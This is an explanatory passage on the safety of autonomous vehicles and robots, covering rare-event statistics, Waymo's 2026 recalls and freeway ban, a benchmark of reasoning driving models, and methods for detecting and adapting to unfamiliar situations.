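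This is because an event's kind is missing from the other 9,999 events in the log only if that event is the sole example of its kind. That is true of 300 of the 10,000 events, so an event drawn from this source is of a kind not found among 9,999 others about 3% of the time.

The rule also works in the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of odd situation, where a recording of 100,000 kilometres contains about 1,000 events and misses about 370 kinds. About 370 other kinds appear exactly once, so the rule gives a 370/1,000, or 37%, chance that the next event is new. The true chance is also 37%, because all the kinds are equally common and about 370 of the 1,000 are missing.

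The estimate depends on how the engineers sort events. A mattress and a garden chair may each appear once if they are logged as separate kinds, but neither counts as new if both are logged as "object in the lane". The rule also can't be used to identify the unseen kinds or to tell whether the van can handle them. Some may be harmless, such as a dog in a raincoat. Like the other guarantees, the rule holds only if next year's events come from the same distribution as last year's, so it could not have predicted the trams.

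### How many kilometres show that a car is safe?

Fatal crashes are so rare that testing for them takes an enormous distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars had the same rate, the probability of no deaths in m miles would be

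exp(−1.09 × m / 100,000,000)

which falls to 5% at 275 million miles, or about 440 million kilometres. A fleet would have to drive that far without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate itself to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

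Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have grown since then, and 4,000 cars at the same pace would take less than four months. The harder problem now is that developers keep changing the software. Strictly speaking, each update produces a new controller, and miles driven by the old one are evidence that the new one is safe only if the update made nothing worse.

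If one type of crash is 100 times as frequent as another, a fleet needs to drive only a hundredth of the distance to show a low rate for it. A fleet can therefore have solid statistics on injuries long before it has them on deaths.

### Why fixing failures one at a time can be slow

Developers could also drive until something goes wrong, fix the problem and keep driving. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that how well this works depends on how the failures are distributed.

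A van might meet a situation it can't handle once per million kilometres. If these situations come in 10 kinds, each of which turns up once per 10 million kilometres, its engineers will probably have seen and fixed all 10 after 50 million kilometres.

Before any fixes, the second van has the same failure rate as the first, but its failures come in 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 10 billion kilometres. After a billion kilometres, its engineers have dealt with about 1,000 failures of some 950 kinds. If each fix works perfectly but cures only one kind, more than 9,000 kinds remain, and the failure rate has fallen by less than 10%. Koopman calls this pattern a heavy tail.

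The Good-Turing rule can help engineers tell which van they have. In the second van's log, about 900 of the 1,000 failures are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next failure will be new is about 90%. In the first van's log, nearly every failure repeats an earlier one.

Koopman's argument is weaker if one fix prevents several kinds of failure. Retraining can do this. The planner in *World Engine*, for example, improved in ordinary driving after retraining on rare scenes. But a fix can also be narrower than its developers think, and then the failure recurs in a slightly different form.

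### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo is the best-documented case in the field, because American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo filed four recalls for its driving system between May and November 2026.

| Recall | Number affected | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, flooded roads | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | Stopped driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding |
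| June, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Entered closed areas and drove at speed | Updated the software and improved its warnings of planned closures |
| November, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and continued | Stopped driving on freeways while it worked on a remedy |
| November, junctions directed by police | 4,488 | Could move off once other traffic hid the officer | Updated the software |

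The first two counts come directly from the filings. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 for both November recalls, as does the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites the NHTSA documents. A press report mentioned in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, which is probably the June number reused by mistake.

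The flood recall followed an event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, but had no final remedy when it filed the report.

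In the same month, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then resumed it. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes an update that helps the cars recognise construction zones better, gives those zones more priority over other freeway hazards and slows a car down when it may be in one.

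The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers counts eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes, but that three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the new incidents happened despite the corrections Waymo had made after May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in the rest of the country.

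One incident behind the ban involved a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to pass the police cars. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that many human drivers don't know what a traffic break is, but they stay behind a police car when they see it weaving in front of them.

The recall over police-directed junctions followed a collision in May. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its system did not reliably keep following an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it.

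An earlier recall involved a similar mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

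### What the recalls say about training

None of these situations is exotic. In February, Waymo had even published a generated scene of a flooded street. Developers can therefore foresee and simulate a kind of situation without producing a car that handles every form of it. The closed-lane failures returned after the June update, which fits Koopman's argument but does not prove it. We don't know how many construction zones the cars passed correctly before and after the update, so we can't tell how much the failure rate changed.

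The filings also do not establish that overfitting was the cause, since the cause field is blank in both 2026 filings described above. The flood report describes a car that detected the hazard but responded too weakly. The June report mentions failures to recognise construction zones, which might come from gaps in training, but also cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. That priority could come from training or from a rule an engineer wrote.

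Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its recalls might suggest. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

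If a fleet drives one kilometre in 10,000 near roadworks, even a large increase in risk there barely changes its overall crash rate per kilometre. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger to road workers.

### Do broad pretraining and reasoning help?

A person who has never encountered a traffic break can work out what to do because they know about police, flashing lights and emergencies from the rest of life. Developers hope to give cars some of this knowledge by starting from networks already trained on huge collections of text and images. Some of these models also reason in words before choosing a path, for example "the right side of my lane is closed, so I will slow down and steer left".

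In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), Wagner, Taş and colleagues tested reasoning models on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual driving scenarios that they recorded over two years. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each planned path gets a score from 0 to 10. A crash scores 0, leaving the road scores 1, and a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction scores up to 4. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7, and only a path like the expert's can score 10.

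The researchers conclude that reasoning models generalise better to these scenarios than other driving models. The table shows all seven models they compared. Path error is the distance from the expert's path. The last column gives the score when the researchers removed the reasoning or hid it from the part of the model that plans the path.

| Model | Reasons first | Mean score | Median score | Mean path error (metres) | Mean score without reasoning |
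|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.5 | 10.90 | |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.5 | 10.04 | |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.5 | 17.67 | |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.5 | 22.12 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.5 | 3.70 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.5 | 3.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.5 | 2.51 | 5.10 |

The conclusion holds for three of the four reasoning models. The exception is AutoVLA, which has a lower mean score than UniAD and DMAD and the largest mean path error of all seven models. The other three reasoning models have the same median score as UniAD and DMAD, so their higher means must come from doing better in some scenarios.

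The last column suggests that the reasoning did not produce the advantage. Without reasoning, three of the models scored slightly higher and one slightly lower. When the researchers made the two Alpamayo models produce nonsense as their reasoning, the planned paths got only moderately worse. Most of the lead must come from something else, perhaps larger networks or more and better training data, but the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

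General-purpose models with no special training in driving provide better evidence for broad pretraining. Wagner and colleagues asked them to reason about the scene and plan a path. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a mean score of 4.18, GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05 and Claude Haiku 4.5 3.57. All three scored higher than UniAD and DMAD, two models built for driving, though Claude Haiku only barely beat DMAD. Knowledge from outside driving seems to carry over to unusual roads. But a car that drives safely while ignoring where it was told to go would also score about 4.

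The paths the models planned often differed from the actions they had just stated. Even for the most consistent model, the path contradicted at least one stated action in half the scenarios. For Alpamayo 2, the best planner, the figure was 86%. The researchers then used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the stated actions into a path. This improved the average scores of eight of the ten models they tested, so those models' stated actions were better on average than their planned paths. It worsened the scores of both Alpamayo models.

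These were open-loop tests. The score correlates more strongly with closed-loop results than path error does (0.59 against −0.45), but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Although the scenarios are rare, they were foreseen, because the researchers chose the categories.

### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

The car may still be safe in a situation that neither the scenario set nor broad knowledge covers, if it detects in time that something is unusual. A detector scores how unfamiliar each scene looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

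Engineers can guarantee that a detector of unfamiliar scenes has a low rate of false alarms. Suppose they score 999 familiar scenes that the detector did not train on and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new familiar scene is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it scores above the threshold at most 1% of the time. This technique is called conformal prediction, and its guarantee holds even if the detector is useless at recognising unfamiliar scenes. No similar guarantee is possible for missed alarms, because it would require a representative sample of situations nobody has foreseen.

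Even the guaranteed rate may be too high. A car that checks one scene a second would have up to 36 false alarms an hour at a rate of 1%. To reduce this to one every ten hours of driving, the engineers would have to raise the threshold until only one familiar scene in 36,000 exceeds it, and the detector would then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

Detectors can also mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones. One approach is to train a network to estimate how probable an image is and treat improbable images as unfamiliar. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that such networks, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on.

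Another approach trains several copies of a controller and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Angelos Filos, Panagiotis Tigas and colleagues tried this in 2020 with simulated cars in situations missing from their training, such as roundabouts and steep hills. The car chose the path that looked best according to its most pessimistic copy. This prevented some failures, but not all. Copies that train on the same scenarios can also learn the same shortcut, so in CoinRun they might all run past a coin that has moved, with no disagreement to signal the problem.

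In 2024, Christopher Agia and colleagues combined two detectors to catch failures in robot arms. The first flags plans that keep changing from one moment to the next. It would miss a robot that smoothly repeats a memorised movement in the wrong place, so they added a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. Together, the two detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

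In 2021, Farid, Sushant Veer and Majumdar used the PAC-Bayes bound to detect when a robot's scenarios no longer match its training distribution. Suppose the bound guarantees that a robot fails in at most 10% of scenarios from that distribution, and the robot then fails in four of its first five attempts at a new site. At a failure rate of 10%, this would happen less than once in 2,000 times, so the distribution has almost certainly changed. In their experiments with grasping and drone flight, a handful of trials was enough to detect a change. The method is not triggered by changes that do not affect the robot's success, such as new wallpaper. However, it needs some failures before it can raise an alarm, which makes it unsuitable for cars, though acceptable for a robot that might drop a cup.

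### Stopping, staying away and adapting

An alarm helps only if the vehicle has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. A car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 58 metres to stop from 64 km/h and about 135 metres from 105 km/h. Jeon and colleagues found roughly one second of warning in their controllers' internal signals, which is far too short to stop from either speed.

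Detecting a hazard is not enough. The Waymo car on the flooded road noticed the water, but slowing down was the wrong response. Stopping is not always right either. A car that stops in a freeway lane is itself a hazard, a drone has to land somewhere, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. Stopping can also cause trouble when many vehicles do it at once. CBS News counts the shutdown of robotaxis during a San Francisco power cut among Waymo's problems. Waymo's June changes therefore made it easier for people to remotely help a car that has entered a freeway construction zone.

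Operators can also keep vehicles away from situations they handle badly. This is the quickest remedy, and Waymo applied it to flooded roads on the day of the incident. It can also make operating conditions match test conditions again, so that the statistical guarantees apply. But a partial restriction works only if the operator knows where the danger will be. An operator can map planned roadworks but can't know in advance where a traffic break will begin. Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, three days after Waymo had tightened its limits. Taking every car off the freeway removes the risk from freeway closures, but it also ends the freeway service.

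Some controllers can adapt to unfamiliar conditions while they work. In 2021, Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk on ground with varying friction and height, carrying different loads. A second network learned to estimate the effect of these conditions from the robot's recent movements, and the controller used this estimate to adjust its steps within a fraction of a second. The training included neither stairs nor ground that sinks, but the real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial, and got down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials.

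Filos and colleagues used a slower kind of adaptation, in which the car queried an expert when the copies of its controller disagreed, then learned from the answer. This improved its driving in some of the unfamiliar situations. But learning in this way changes the controller after its engineers have tested it, so the earlier test results may not apply.

Adaptation works best when the controller gets useful feedback before anything irreversible happens. A walking robot can sense mud giving way under its first step and place the next one differently. But a car has no such chance to adjust to a lane closure if the first sign it responds to is a worker standing in the road.
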